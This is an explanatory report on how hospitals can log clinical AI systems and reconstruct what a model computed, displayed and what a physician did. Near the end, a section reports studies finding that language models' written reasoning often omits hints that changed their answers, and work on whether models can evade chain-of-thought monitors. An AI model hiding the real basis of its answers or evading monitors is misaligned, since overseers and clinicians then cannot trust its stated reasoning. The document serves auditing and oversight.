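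Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that drafts visit notes in primary care. After several months, the patient safety office finds a cluster of patients who received late follow-up for abnormal results, and in many cases the physician had used the assistant. The office would want to know which version and prompt template were active at each visit, whether anyone had changed them, and who had approved the expansion from a small group of early users. The proposed log could provide all of this information. It would not show what the assistant wrote for a particular patient, because by default it stores hashes and short redacted summaries instead of the text. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Someone who still has the text can use the hash to check that it is unchanged, but nobody can recover a long document from its hash.

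| Format | One record covers | Model's inputs and outputs | Human response | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLog | One run of a model | Both | Feedback, if anyone gives it | Thresholds, approvals and other settings |
| FHIR AuditEvent | One action in a computer system | Not by design | Actions such as opening or changing data | What the model computed |
| FHIR Provenance, with HL7's AI guide | The origin of data in the chart | Both, if the hospital stores the prompt and data | Can name a human reviewer | Runs that add nothing to the chart |
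| Audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues | One change, decision or request | Hashes and summaries | Approvals and waivers by managers | The content itself |

MedLog and the audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues would work well together. MedLog could show that a score of 0.9 produced no alarm, and the audit trail could show that someone had changed the alarm rules the day before. Linking their records depends on shared identifiers. If one log uses the vendor's version number and the other uses the hospital's name for the installation, someone has to keep a dated list that matches them.

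### How many records the pilots produced

Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) dates the protocol version with four pilots to June 28, 2026. The pilots differ enormously in volume, mostly because they used different triggers for creating a record.

| Pilot | Days | Patients | Records | When the software created a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern, organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 | Every five minutes |
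| Ho Chi Minh City, severe tetanus | 289 | 15 | 3,406 | When the predicted probability crossed 50% |
| San Diego, reporting on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 | At each call to a language model |
| New York, missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | At booking, then nightly in the week before |

The New York figure appears to include only one prediction per appointment, because the analysis used only the last prediction before each visit. The model probably ran several times as often.

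The Bern total averages about 1,056 records per admission. At one run every five minutes, that is 88 hours, a plausible average stay in intensive care. A continuously occupied bed would generate 288 records a day, or about 105,000 a year, so a unit with 20 such beds would generate about 2.1 million a year.

A fixed schedule like this lets reviewers check whether the log is complete by counting its records. A patient who spent exactly three days in the unit should have 864 records. If there are only 800, more than five hours of runs are missing, and the times of the remaining records will show when. Reviewers can't check a chatbot's log this way, because there is no set number of questions a physician should have asked.

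Noori and colleagues estimate that a hospital logging all its AI would need gigabytes to terabytes of storage a day, compared with kilobytes to gigabytes for older system logs. Much of the difference comes from images and from systems that call a model many times to answer one question.

### Pointers and copies

A record can point to data instead of containing them. In Bern, each MedLog record held pointers to the relevant cells of the hospital's database. Noori and colleagues chose this design because it required few changes to a system already in use. Pointers also save space and avoid duplicating sensitive data.

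A pointer in the log can mislead a reviewer if the data it refers to change later. Suppose a laboratory reports a lactate of 4.1, the model uses it at 7:00, and the laboratory corrects it to 2.1 at 9:00. If the correction overwrites the original value, a reviewer who follows the pointer will find 2.1, and the model will seem to have raised an alarm over a nearly normal value. A pointer is safe only if the database keeps every earlier version and the pointer identifies the one the model used.

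Pointers can also break when a hospital replaces its systems. The Bern hospital moved to a new data management system in 2024, and the BEACON team had to remap the model's inputs to it. Any pointer into the old database would also have needed remapping, unless someone had preserved the old tables.

The software can store a hash of the data beside the pointer, so that a reviewer who follows the pointer can check whether the data have changed since the model used them. If they have, the reviewer knows not to rely on them but can't recover the old value from the hash.

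Copying the values of ordinary chart data into the log takes little storage. BEACON turns 25 clinical variables into almost 600 numbers for its circulatory model, and 18 variables into more than 300 for its respiratory model. Storing about 900 numbers for each of the 223,840 records, at eight bytes per number, would take roughly 1.6 gigabytes before compression. The case for pointers is much stronger for scans and continuous waveforms, which are large and which hospitals seldom edit.

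Copies of a log also need careful labels. For their analysis, the Bern team exported the records to a table that included the time until the *next* laboratory measurement, which they calculated afterward and the model could not have known. Anyone using such a table to judge a decision has to separate the model's inputs from the columns added in hindsight.

### Sampling

Hospitals can also save space by recording only some runs in full. Noori and colleagues describe a compact record for general monitoring and a full trace, with the intermediate steps, for cases that need reconstruction. A hospital might keep full traces of all runs during a trial or after an update, then of only a random sample or the runs that seem risky.

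Random sampling works well for measuring a model's average performance but badly for investigating one patient, because nobody knows beforehand which patient that will be. Suppose software saves the full trace of each run with a 5% probability, independently of the others, and a patient's episode involves 12 runs. The chance that it saves at least one full trace is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, but the chance that it saves the trace of the run before the disputed decision is only 5%.

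The hospital would have to trace about 22% of runs to have a 95% chance of at least one trace in 12 runs. It could instead trace every run for a sample of patients. At the same 5% rate, one patient in 20 would have all 12 runs traced. This is better for studying how episodes unfold, but it leaves most injured patients without any trace.

Software that selects risky runs to log has to judge the risk at the time, often by the model's own score. The pilot in Ho Chi Minh City is an extreme case, since runs with a probability below 50% left no record. If the model had given a patient a probability of 40% and the patient had then deteriorated, a reviewer would have found nothing to examine. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by risk favors cases that people already recognize as unusual. This method also tends to discard falsely reassuring scores, which are among the errors most likely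 to harm a patient.

A better compromise is to keep a compact record of every run, with its inputs and output, and to sample only the bulky intermediate steps. Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping detailed traces for a shorter time than the summaries. A hospital could, for example, keep all traces for a month, and after that only those of patients involved in an incident or complaint. This would preserve the trace of a missed infection, which usually becomes obvious within days, but not of a missed cancer discovered two years later.

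### Keeping the log outside the medical record

MedLog records contain patients' data and traces of individual clinicians' behavior, so Noori and colleagues want hospitals to protect them as they do the EHR, by restricting access and logging who views them. To limit exposure, they also suggest that hospitals keep in the chart any AI outputs that influence care, store pointers to those outputs in MedLog, and treat MedLog as separate from the legal medical record.

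Under HIPAA, patients have a right to see their "designated record set", which includes their medical and billing records and other records used to make decisions about them. If the hospital excludes MedLog from that set, a patient who requests the chart may receive the score but not the inputs used to calculate it, and would then be unable to tell if the model had used someone else's laboratory result.

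The exclusion may not always hold, because the definition depends partly on how people use a record, not just on what the hospital calls it. If physicians regularly open the log to see why a score is high before deciding on treatment, a patient would have a good argument that the log belongs in the set. A hospital can more easily exclude a log that only engineers consult.

Noori and colleagues propose giving patients access to MedLog data by including it in the downloads that American patients can already get through the "Blue Button" program. A hospital that keeps the log separate could still provide this access, but it would have to choose to.

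### What tamper-evidence can establish

If a log may be used against the organization that keeps it, a reviewer will want to know whether anyone has altered it. MedLog's write-once endpoints prevent ordinary programs from editing old messages, but they would not stop an administrator who can open the underlying database.

Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain to make such changes visible. The software computes a hash from the first entry and stores it there. It computes each later entry's hash from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes entry 50, its content no longer matches its hash. Correcting that hash causes a mismatch at entry 51, and so on to the end of the log. Their program recalculates the whole chain and reports the first entry that does not match.

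An administrator with full control could still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Someone could also delete the last ten entries, leaving a shorter chain with no mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain reveals truncation, but it does so only if someone outside the administrator's control holds a recent hash or a count of the entries. They suggest that organizations sign their entries or register hashes with an outside timestamping service, which seems worth doing for a log that may end up in court.

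Some designs store the log on a blockchain, a chain of this sort that many computers hold jointly. Alu and Oluwadare point out that public blockchains can be too slow for clinical work and prefer a network restricted to approved organizations. For most hospitals, sending one hash a day to an outside party would be far simpler and still expose any change to entries older than a day.

None of these methods can reveal an event that the software never recorded. Ojewale and colleagues describe a verified log as "complete relative to the stored log". If a hospital switches logging off for a night, or the software sends records for only 11 of 12 runs, the remaining entries will still form a perfect chain. A hash chain also preserves mistakes, so a score filed under the wrong patient will pass every check. To find omissions, a reviewer has to compare the log with an independent record, such as the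 schedule of runs, the alert log or the vendor's bills.

### Security and trade secrets

Vendors have reasons to dislike detailed logs. Noori and colleagues describe several attacks that a large collection of records would make easier. A competitor with enough pairs of inputs and outputs could train an imitation of the model. An attacker could reconstruct the hidden instructions that make a commercial chatbot work well, or might determine whether a particular person's data was in the training set, which would threaten that person's privacy as well as the vendor.

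Noori and colleagues reply that hospitals and vendors should agree on technical safeguards and on contracts that forbid reverse engineering, and that records can be labeled to show who owns which data. Hospitals would also keep the full logs on their own systems and share only anonymized or combined results. These measures would partly reassure vendors, but a contract mainly provides a remedy after someone has broken it, and Noori and colleagues do not test whether the technical safeguards work.

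The objection is much weaker when a reviewer examines a single case. Copying a model takes a great many examples, whereas the reviewer may need a few dozen records about one patient. A hospital could give reviewers access to one patient's records at a time and refuse requests for bulk copies.

Hidden instructions are harder to handle because even one complete record of a chatbot's inputs would reveal them. Ojewale and colleagues describe a method for sharing evidence between companies that might solve this problem. A company publishes a signed reference and a hash but keeps the content private. A chatbot vendor could give the hospital a hash of its instructions with every answer. If a patient were later harmed, the vendor could disclose the text in confidence, and the reviewer could check that it matched the hash. The contract would have to require the vendor to keep every version of its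 instructions for as long as a claim was possible.

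## Reconstructing what the system computed and displayed

A reviewer who has the log can work through the system's side of a case in five steps: identify the model's version and alert threshold, recover the data available to the model at the time, read the stored output, establish what appeared on the screen, and re-run the model only if no stored output exists. A re-run requires only a copy of the model and an extract from the hospital's database, but using the wrong data or version can produce an alert that never happened or remove one that did.

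In an invented case, a model scores ward patients for deterioration every 15 minutes and alerts when the score reaches 0.60. A nurse draws blood for a lactate test at 01:50. The laboratory reports the result at 02:40, and at 02:52 it reaches the table that the model reads. The stored scores are 0.41 at 02:45 and 0.68 at 03:00. The patient comes to harm, and the hospital wants to know when the system first gave a warning.

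| What the reviewer relies on | Score | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stored outputs | 0.41 at 02:45, 0.68 at 03:00 | An alert was due at 03:00 |
| Re-run on warehouse data that date the lactate by its draw time | 0.66 at 02:00 | Staff ignored a warning for an hour |
| Re-run with the version installed three weeks later | 0.57 at 03:00 | The system missed the patient |

Both re-runs are wrong about that night, and they would lead the hospital to blame different parties.

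### The version and the threshold

The same score can indicate different levels of risk in two versions of one product. The eCART score predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) compared version 5 with version 2. Moderate risk began at 21 in version 2 and at 93 in version 5, so a patient with a score of 50 would have been at moderate risk or higher in version 2 but not in version 5.

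A second problem in the invented case is that the reviewer compares the later version's score, 0.57, with 0.60, the threshold for the version it replaced. If the hospital lowered the threshold to 0.55 when it installed the later version, that version would also have raised an alert at 03:00. The reviewer therefore needs the version and the threshold that were in use together.

The inference record should include the version, and the hospital's change log should match. An installation date doesn't establish which version was in use, because a hospital can install a version days before switching it on, or use a feature flag, a setting that turns it on only for some users or wards. Ojewale and colleagues warn that such details are often scattered across configuration files, developers' tools and email threads. If no source gives the version, a sudden change in the ward's average score can help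 date the switch, although a change in the patients could also shift the score.

Documentation sometimes gives what a threshold was chosen to achieve instead of its value. For example, the Bern team set BEACON's threshold to catch 80% of events in its test data. A reviewer needs the resulting value and the date it was last changed.

### The data as they stood when the model ran

A laboratory result has several timestamps. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) lists the time of the order, the planned and actual times of collection, and the times when the preliminary and final results become available. It recommends using the result time for a model's inputs and the collection time for working out when the patient became ill. These two times can differ by more than a day, as they often do for positive blood cultures.

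In the invented case, even the result time of 02:40 is slightly too early, because the lactate value didn't reach the model's table until 02:52. A reviewer who used 02:40 would include the value in the 02:45 run and would probably get an alert 15 minutes before the real one.

The chart may not show when a result reached the model. The live version of eCART received its data as a stream of messages in a standard hospital format, and a hospital that keeps such messages can often establish when each value arrived. Elsewhere, the arrival time may be impossible to separate from the times of earlier steps. *Challenges in detecting and predicting adverse drug events via distributed analysis* reports that some laboratory values from German university hospitals had identical timestamps for ordering, sampling, receipt, analysis and transmission. With data like these, a reviewer should give the earliest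 and latest times the model could have received the result.

Notes can cause worse errors than laboratory results. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of test questions built from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymized hospital records. One question asked a model to predict, as of 16:18, whether a patient would die in the hospital. The patient died at 21:56, and the hospital's system stored the discharge summary the next morning. But the summary had a chart time of midnight, before the prediction time, so the test gave the model a document that recorded the death.

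Wu and colleagues filter everything by the time it became available, and their rules would serve a reviewer well:

- A row in the database can exist while some of its fields are still empty. The row for an admission, for instance, later gains the discharge time and whether the patient died.
- An X-ray can be available before the radiologist has finished the report on it.
- A continuous treatment has a start time from the beginning, but no final duration or total amount until it ends.
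- Diagnosis codes have no entry time in MIMIC-IV, so Wu and colleagues treat them as unavailable until 24 hours after discharge.

A reviewer can also remove too much information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) advises evaluators to reconstruct and freeze the information visible when the model ran, but notes that this may include unplanned tests and frequent observations, which may improve the prediction. At 02:00 in the invented case, the lactate result was not yet available, but the chart could already show that a nurse had drawn the sample. If the model uses the presence of a lactate test as an input, a reviewer who deletes the whole row will get a different score from the original.

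### How much re-extracted data change the scores

Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured the effect at University of Michigan Health in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021). Their model predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that patients can catch in the hospital. They ran it daily for almost a year on data extracted in near real time. They then scored the same 26,864 hospital stays again using data from the research warehouse, a database that receives copies of the hospital's records a day to a week later.

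The two methods' highest scores for each stay had a correlation of 0.9. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed at least once, but only 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Some differed because, for example, staff had changed the start and end dates of medications, or because flags for abnormal laboratory results could appear up to a day after the results. Others differed because the software had processed the same ward locations in two ways.

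The warehouse data made the model look slightly better. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. It was 0.767 live and 0.783 on the warehouse data, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four years later, Churpek and colleagues found a similar gap for eCART in 162,335 hospital stays, with an AUROC of 0.817 live and 0.825 recalculated. The average score was 53 live and 49 recalculated. They suggest that staff had corrected some values after the live run and backdated some vital signs. For example, a nurse might measure blood pressure at 02:00 but enter it at 04:00 under the earlier time.

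Gaps of this size would seldom change a hospital's opinion of a model as a whole, but they don't reliably indicate the error for one patient. In Michigan, the two methods differed by more than 0.5 for 46 stays, and in 41 of these the live system had failed to run on many days. Recalculation fills those days with scores that did not exist at the time. With eCART, the live system produced about 17.1 million scores and the recalculation only 15.3 million, so at least 1.8 million live scores are missing from the reconstruction.

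Forms that staff complete late can make the difference much larger. At a National Health Service trust in Britain, a model that predicts demand for intensive care beds used data from preassessment and booking forms. These data were 85–95% complete in retrospect but only 45–55% complete when the model ran live, according to *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed*. A reviewer who re-ran this model on today's records could easily give it data from a form that was still blank when the model originally ran.

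Ötles and colleagues conclude that hospitals need a way to see the database as it was at any past moment. Without one, a reviewer should at least extract the data soon, before further corrections, and keep the extract unchanged. In Michigan, most updates came within 30 days of discharge, so a review that begins months later will usually start from altered records.

### The stored output and what reached the screen

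The stored output is the best evidence of what the model computed, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reconstruction. Reviewers can still check it against the recovered data. In the invented case, the new lactate should first appear in the 03:00 record. If it is already in the 02:45 record, either the arrival time is wrong or someone added the input later, and the reviewer should find out which before relying on the 0.41.

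Two systems can correctly hold different numbers for the same run. The model behind eCART produces a probability, which the software converts to a score from 0 to 100. The software also sends only the first score for each time back to the chart, so the vendor's server could hold scores that the chart lacks. Rounding can also mislead, because a score of 0.596 appears as 0.60 on a screen with two decimals but is below a threshold of 0.60.

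With a threshold of 0.60, a score of 0.68 means that an alert was due, but it may not have appeared. In Bern, silencing rules applied and some alerts were withheld. The hospital was also testing BEACON in a trial in which units of the intensive care department switched between periods with and without its alerts, so a reviewer would need the trial's schedule. In Michigan, Ötles and colleagues were running the model silently, so nobody caring for the patients could see the scores. A later reviewer who found those scores stored in the data warehouse could wrongly conclude that clinicians had seen them.

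A log can prove that an alert was delivered without showing who received it. In the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, the system sent alerts by email, to a Microsoft Teams channel and to a laptop. Noori and colleagues explain that the recipient was a study doctor who was not involved in the patient's care. An entry such as "delivered at 03:00" is therefore only useful with the recipient's name and role.

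Without an alert, it is harder to establish whether a score was on a user's screen. The New York hospitals' software shows its prediction of missed appointments on several pages, including an optional column in the schedule, so what a user sees depends on the local settings. It also depends on when the page was loaded. If a ward's patient list refreshes only when someone reloads it, a list opened at 02:50 in the invented case would still show 0.41 after 03:00. The most convincing way to reconstruct the display would be to load the settings from that date into a test copy of the EHR and open the page as a user with the same role. This would show what the software could display, but the audit log is needed to establish whether the physician opened the page.

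### When a re-run is justified

Re-running the model is reasonable if the original output is not in the inference record, the chart or the alert log, and the vendor has no copy. The reviewer should first rule out that the original run failed, because in that case a re-run would produce a score that no one could have received.

The re-run needs the original version of the model, the code that prepared its inputs, and the data as they stood at the time. A reviewer can test this setup by repeating nearby runs whose outputs are still on record. If the score for 02:30 were missing in the invented case, the reviewer would first re-run 02:45 and 03:00 to see whether they gave 0.41 and 0.68. If they did, the estimate for 02:30 would deserve considerable weight. If 02:45 gave 0.66 instead, the re-run had probably included the lactate too early.

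If the reviewer cannot tell whether an input had arrived, they can run the model with and without it. Scores of 0.35 and 0.50 would both fall below the threshold, so the uncertainty would not affect whether an alert was due. If the scores were 0.50 and 0.65, only one would fall below the threshold. The re-run could not then settle whether an alert was due, and the reviewer should report both scores.

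This approach works for most risk scores because they are fixed calculations. The same version with the same inputs gives the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. Language models often give different outputs even when the version and inputs are the same.

### Why a language model can answer the same question differently

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a raw score, which the software turns into a probability:

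p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the raw score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose "start" has a raw score of 2.0, "delay" has 1.5, and no other token is plausible. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 62% and 38%. Two runs with an identical prompt would choose different words 47% of the time, and everything after that word could also differ.

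Setting the temperature close to zero often fails to make a model's output repeatable. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that it should in principle, because the model then always chooses the most probable token. But computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order of an addition can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A vendor's server usually processes a physician's question in a batch with other users' questions, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, describes this as a common cause of the variation. The answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which no hospital log would record.

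These differences matter most when several tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them across several models and processor types, and found negligible variation for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A chatbot would probably repeat a drug's name reliably but vary more on whether to start the drug now or wait for another test, and that decision is more likely to be disputed.

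A reviewer may also be unable to control the settings. Wu and colleagues report that the interfaces for Claude and GPT-5.6 do not accept a temperature setting when the model's reasoning is switched on. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "seed" setting and a "system fingerprint" to help users track such changes. A hospital should store the fingerprint with each answer, because a different fingerprint during the review would be a sign that the vendor had changed the system.

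In the best recent measurement in a clinical setting, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol the same questions about patients' records five times. On questions about text records, it gave exactly the same set of answers in all five runs 71% of the time when it searched the record itself and 75% when it received a prepared extract. On questions involving chest X-rays, the figures were 30% and 42%. Many questions asked for a list, so one extra diagnosis counted as a difference. The overall accuracy score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points out of 100. A model's benchmark score can therefore stay nearly constant while its answer about a particular patient changes from one run to the next.

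### The San Diego pilot

Noori and colleagues measured consistency in a working hospital system at the University of California San Diego. The system used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to complete a federal quality report on sepsis care. It extracted facts from charts and did not advise physicians about treatment. For each question, the model produced seven answers and the software took a majority vote.

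The researchers compared the seven answers in pairs, 21 in all. If one answer differed from the other six and those six matched, 15 pairs (71%) still agreed. Across 48 patients, mean agreement was 95.4%, and all seven answers matched for 83.6% of patient-question combinations.

| Question | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the patient pregnant? | 100% |
| Did the patient refuse treatment? | 98.9% |
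| Where did the patient go on discharge? | 98.9% |
| Had the patient already left the hospital when the note was written? | 90.0% |
| Did the patient have severe sepsis? | 88.4% |
| Did the patient have an infection? | 86.4% |

Agreement was lower when the model had to interpret a note instead of finding a recorded fact. The answers about whether the patient had already left differed at least once for 36.6% of the patients concerned. The notes could describe a move to another ward or a trip for a procedure, and the model had to decide whether this counted as leaving. Most questions that physicians ask about a diagnosis or treatment are more like this one than like the question of whether a chart records a pregnancy.

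The model produced all seven answers within one run, from the same notes and with the same version. A re-run a year later could differ in each of these respects, so agreement could well be lower than 95.4%. The figure does not measure accuracy, since seven identical answers can all be wrong.

### What repeated runs can establish

*AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues that medicine should rely on logs instead of exact re-runs of language models, which it calls neither realistic nor especially useful. This is right for a commercial chatbot, because the vendor controls the version and the servers. The argument is less convincing for a model that a hospital runs itself, because *Stochastic CHAOS* describes software that produces identical outputs across repeated runs, even when the batches vary. But a hospital careful enough to set that up would probably also have stored the model's answers, so it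 would have less need to re-run the model.

If the original answer is lost, a reviewer can ask the system the same question many times and count the answers. If 19 of 20 runs recommend urgent antibiotics, the physician probably received that advice. Rare answers are harder to rule out, because an answer that never appears in 20 runs could still have a true frequency as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). If thousands of physicians use a chatbot, even an answer it gives 1% of the time will reach some of them every day.

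The count describes the model and prompt used in the test, so it is relevant to the disputed answer only if the model version, hidden instructions, patient data and retrieved documents were the same. The physician's memory of the question is a weak substitute for the prompt, since a small change in wording can change the answer.

### Explanations computed afterward

Many risk models come with an explanation, such as a list of the inputs that raised the score most. If the hospital did not store this list, a reviewer can compute a new one, but it may not match what the physician saw. Using later data or another version of the model can change both the score and the explanation, and the explanation can change even when the score does not.

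A widely used method, SHAP, compares the patient with a reference group and divides the difference in score among the inputs. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the group's average. If the model adds 0.10 to the score for each unit of lactate, a patient's lactate of 4.0 contributes 0.25 when compared with ward patients who average 1.5, but 0.10 when compared with intensive care patients who average 3.0. If breathing rate contributes 0.15 in both comparisons, lactate ranks first in one explanation and second in the other, although the patient, the model and the score are the same. Another common method, LIME, tests random variations of the patient's data, so two explanations of the same score can differ unless the software fixes the random draws.

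The Bern team avoided the problem by storing importance scores with each BEACON run. These scores are good evidence of what the explanation software calculated at the time, but a reviewer still has to establish whether the screen displayed them. A general ranking of inputs can't replace these run-specific scores, because it averages over the whole model. Churpek and colleagues found that the highest breathing rate of the previous 24 hours was one of eCART's most important inputs, but a particular patient's score may have risen because of something else.

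A reviewer may also want to know whether the lactate result caused the alert in the invented case. The score's rise from 0.41 to 0.68 suggests it did, but other inputs could have changed in the same 15 minutes. Even though the original output exists, it is useful to re-run the original model version on the 03:00 data with the earlier lactate value, if there was one, or with the value missing. If the score falls to 0.45, the model would not have alerted without the new result. The reviewer should keep this finding about the model separate from the record of what the system displayed.

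### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

A log may include the reasoning a language model wrote out before answering, but this text can omit things that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, it was mentioned in only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning and 39% of DeepSeek R1's.

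Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may not apply to a chatbot in use today. The problem still matters in medicine because prompts often contain this kind of hint. A physician who asks about chest pain may add that a colleague suspects anxiety. The model could follow that suggestion but justify its answer using only the heart tracing and blood results. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would conclude that the test results had determined the model's answer.

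*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the model then needs the intermediate steps. The steps of a long dose calculation may therefore deserve more trust than the reasons given for a diagnosis the model could have named immediately. A reviewer can also test whether the colleague's remark influenced the answer by removing the remark and running the question many times. If the answers change substantially, the remark mattered, whether or not the original reasoning mentioned it.

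The reasoning in the log may differ from what the physician read. If the software showed the physician a shorter rationale, that text is the relevant evidence of what the physician knew.

For systems that search the chart, the list of searches and results is stronger evidence than the model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues record every search their system makes and what it returns, so a reviewer can see whether the model ever retrieved a particular laboratory result. This doesn't prove that the model used the result. In one of their examples, GPT-5.6 Sol did not use the entry that should have decided the answer, even though its prompt contained the patient's full record.

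## Reconstructing what the physician saw, thought and did

In the invented case, the model's score crossed the alert threshold at 03:00. Five later entries concern the physician, and the table shows what each one can establish if the logs are intact.

| Entry | What it proves | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:07:10, alert appears as the chart opens | The software sent the alert to a session under the physician's account | The physician could have read it | Whether the physician was looking at the screen |
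| 03:07:14, alert dismissed as "already being treated" | Someone in that session chose this reason within four seconds | The physician believed treatment was under way | Whether they read the alert, which treatment they meant, and whether the patient was getting it |
| 03:07:40, laboratory screen opens | The session requested the page with the new lactate result | The physician wanted to check the results, perhaps because of the alert | Which results they read and what they concluded |
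| 03:31, blood cultures ordered | The physician's account placed an order to test the blood for bacteria | The physician suspected an infection by then | When the suspicion began and what caused it |
| 06:30, signed note says the physician considered sepsis at 03:10 | The physician adopted this version of events at 06:30 | They may have thought of sepsis at about 03:10 | Whether they thought so then or worked it out later |

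The alert was due at 03:00 but didn't appear until someone opened the chart at 03:07. The delay came from how the hospital set up its alerts, so the reviewer shouldn't count it against the physician.

The override reason is the easiest entry to check, because the chart records treatment separately. If a nurse gave antibiotics at 02:15, the reason was probably true. If the patient received only fluids, the physician may still have answered honestly, believing the problem was dehydration. The cultures fit the reason poorly, since doctors normally take them before starting antibiotics. But doctors sometimes repeat cultures, so an auditor would need to ask the physician about them before concluding that the reason was false.

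Entries from before the alert can be just as useful. Someone ordered the lactate test before 01:50, over an hour before the alert was due. If this physician ordered it, they were probably already worried about the patient. If a nurse ordered it under a standing protocol, the order reveals little about what the physician thought.

The reviewer needs the note's editing history as well as the time of signing. Tewfik and colleagues explain that an audit log can show that someone wrote a note hours before or after its timestamp. If the physician typed the sentence about sepsis at 03:12 and signed the note at 06:30, the sentence is good evidence of what they thought that night. It is much weaker evidence if they first typed it at 06:20, after the patient had collapsed.

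No entry covers the 23 minutes between the laboratory screen and the cultures. The physician may have examined the patient, phoned a senior colleague or dealt with another emergency. Phone records, the vital signs that nurses entered and the physician's activity in other patients' charts can narrow this down. A reviewer who requests the audit log for only one patient will miss the activity in other charts.

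The reviewer should also ask the physician what happened, as early as possible and before showing them the timeline. A physician who has just learned that the laboratory screen opened at 03:07:40 could sincerely "remember" reading the lactate result at that moment.

### Who clicked, and what an entry means

An audit log identifies the account, but not always the person using it. If the physician left a session open at the ward desk, a colleague could have dismissed the alert under the physician's name. Badge readers, the duty roster and activity under the same account on another computer can help rule this out.

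*Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* describes the access log in Epic's EHR as a record of clicks that display or change patient data, so reading a page that is already open produces no entry. The log also didn't reliably identify which hospital visit each click concerned, so the researchers matched clicks to operations by patient and time. They excluded patients with more than one visit in a month because the match would have been ambiguous. A reviewer auditing a particular patient's care can't exclude that patient, and so may have to decide whether a physician who opened the chart was looking at the current illness or finishing the paperwork for an earlier one.

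The names of log entries can also mislead. An entry called "results viewed" might appear when a user opens the laboratory screen, or when the software loads that screen in the background. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, tried to track how primary care physicians opened and answered alerts in their EHR inboxes. To interpret the log, a physician performed actions in the EHR and a data manager then looked for the entries those actions had produced. A reviewer can do the same in a test copy of the EHR by opening a chart, dismissing an alert and comparing the new entries with the disputed ones. Reviewers should run this quick test before going ahead with a case that depends on one entry.

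Some logs are too poor for this kind of reconstruction. Cruz-Correia, Boldt and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails*, examined seven logs from four Portuguese hospitals. Only three were complete and only three were understandable. Just one contained enough information to check its consistency, and 1.6% of the actions in it came after the user had supposedly logged out. A reviewer can easily repeat this check. The data are from 2011 and 2012, and certified American EHRs now have to meet stricter requirements. But the logs from the radiology and image-storage systems were worse than those from the patient records, and a hospital may well run its image-reading AI alongside similar systems.

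One of the Portuguese hospitals had used its log to find emergency doctors who discharged patients without opening the radiology report. Logs are well suited to this question because the absence of any entry is fairly strong evidence that the doctor did not read the report in that system, whereas an entry shows only that the report was on a screen. The reviewer still has to rule out other ways the doctor could have learned the findings, such as a phone call from the radiologist or a separate image viewer with its own log.

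### How accurate the times are

The recorded time of a single click is usually reliable if the clocks are synchronized. Most errors arise when someone estimates a duration from a series of clicks, such as the time a physician spent reading.

Researchers seldom check these durations. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 articles and found only eight that reported any validation. Several of the eight compared the logs with clinicians' own reports, a weak standard because people often misjudge how long they spend on a task.

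Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022) made one of the more careful comparisons of audit logs with direct observation. In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, they had observers time 101 primary care visits to nine physicians at three clinics. Measures calculated from the audit log, such as how long the physician spent on the computer in the examination room, differed from the observed times by less than 0.8 minutes.

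That is accurate enough for studying how clinics work, but 0.8 minutes is 48 seconds, and the invented case depends on gaps of 4 and 26 seconds. Yan and colleagues also adjusted their method after comparing it with the observations, so the log could be less accurate in a clinic where nobody had made such adjustments. The log didn't record when physicians entered or left the room, so the team filled in those times with random draws from the durations that the observers had recorded. This works for averages over many visits, but it couldn't establish when a particular physician reached a particular bedside.

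Screen recordings are a better standard for time on the computer, because they capture what the display contained between clicks. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) used them to check log-based times in a 36-bed children's intensive care unit at Stanford. It was the only one of the 102 articles to validate a log this way. A hospital that records sessions for security or training should save the relevant recording at once, since it could show whether the alert covered half the screen or appeared in a corner, though not where the physician was looking.

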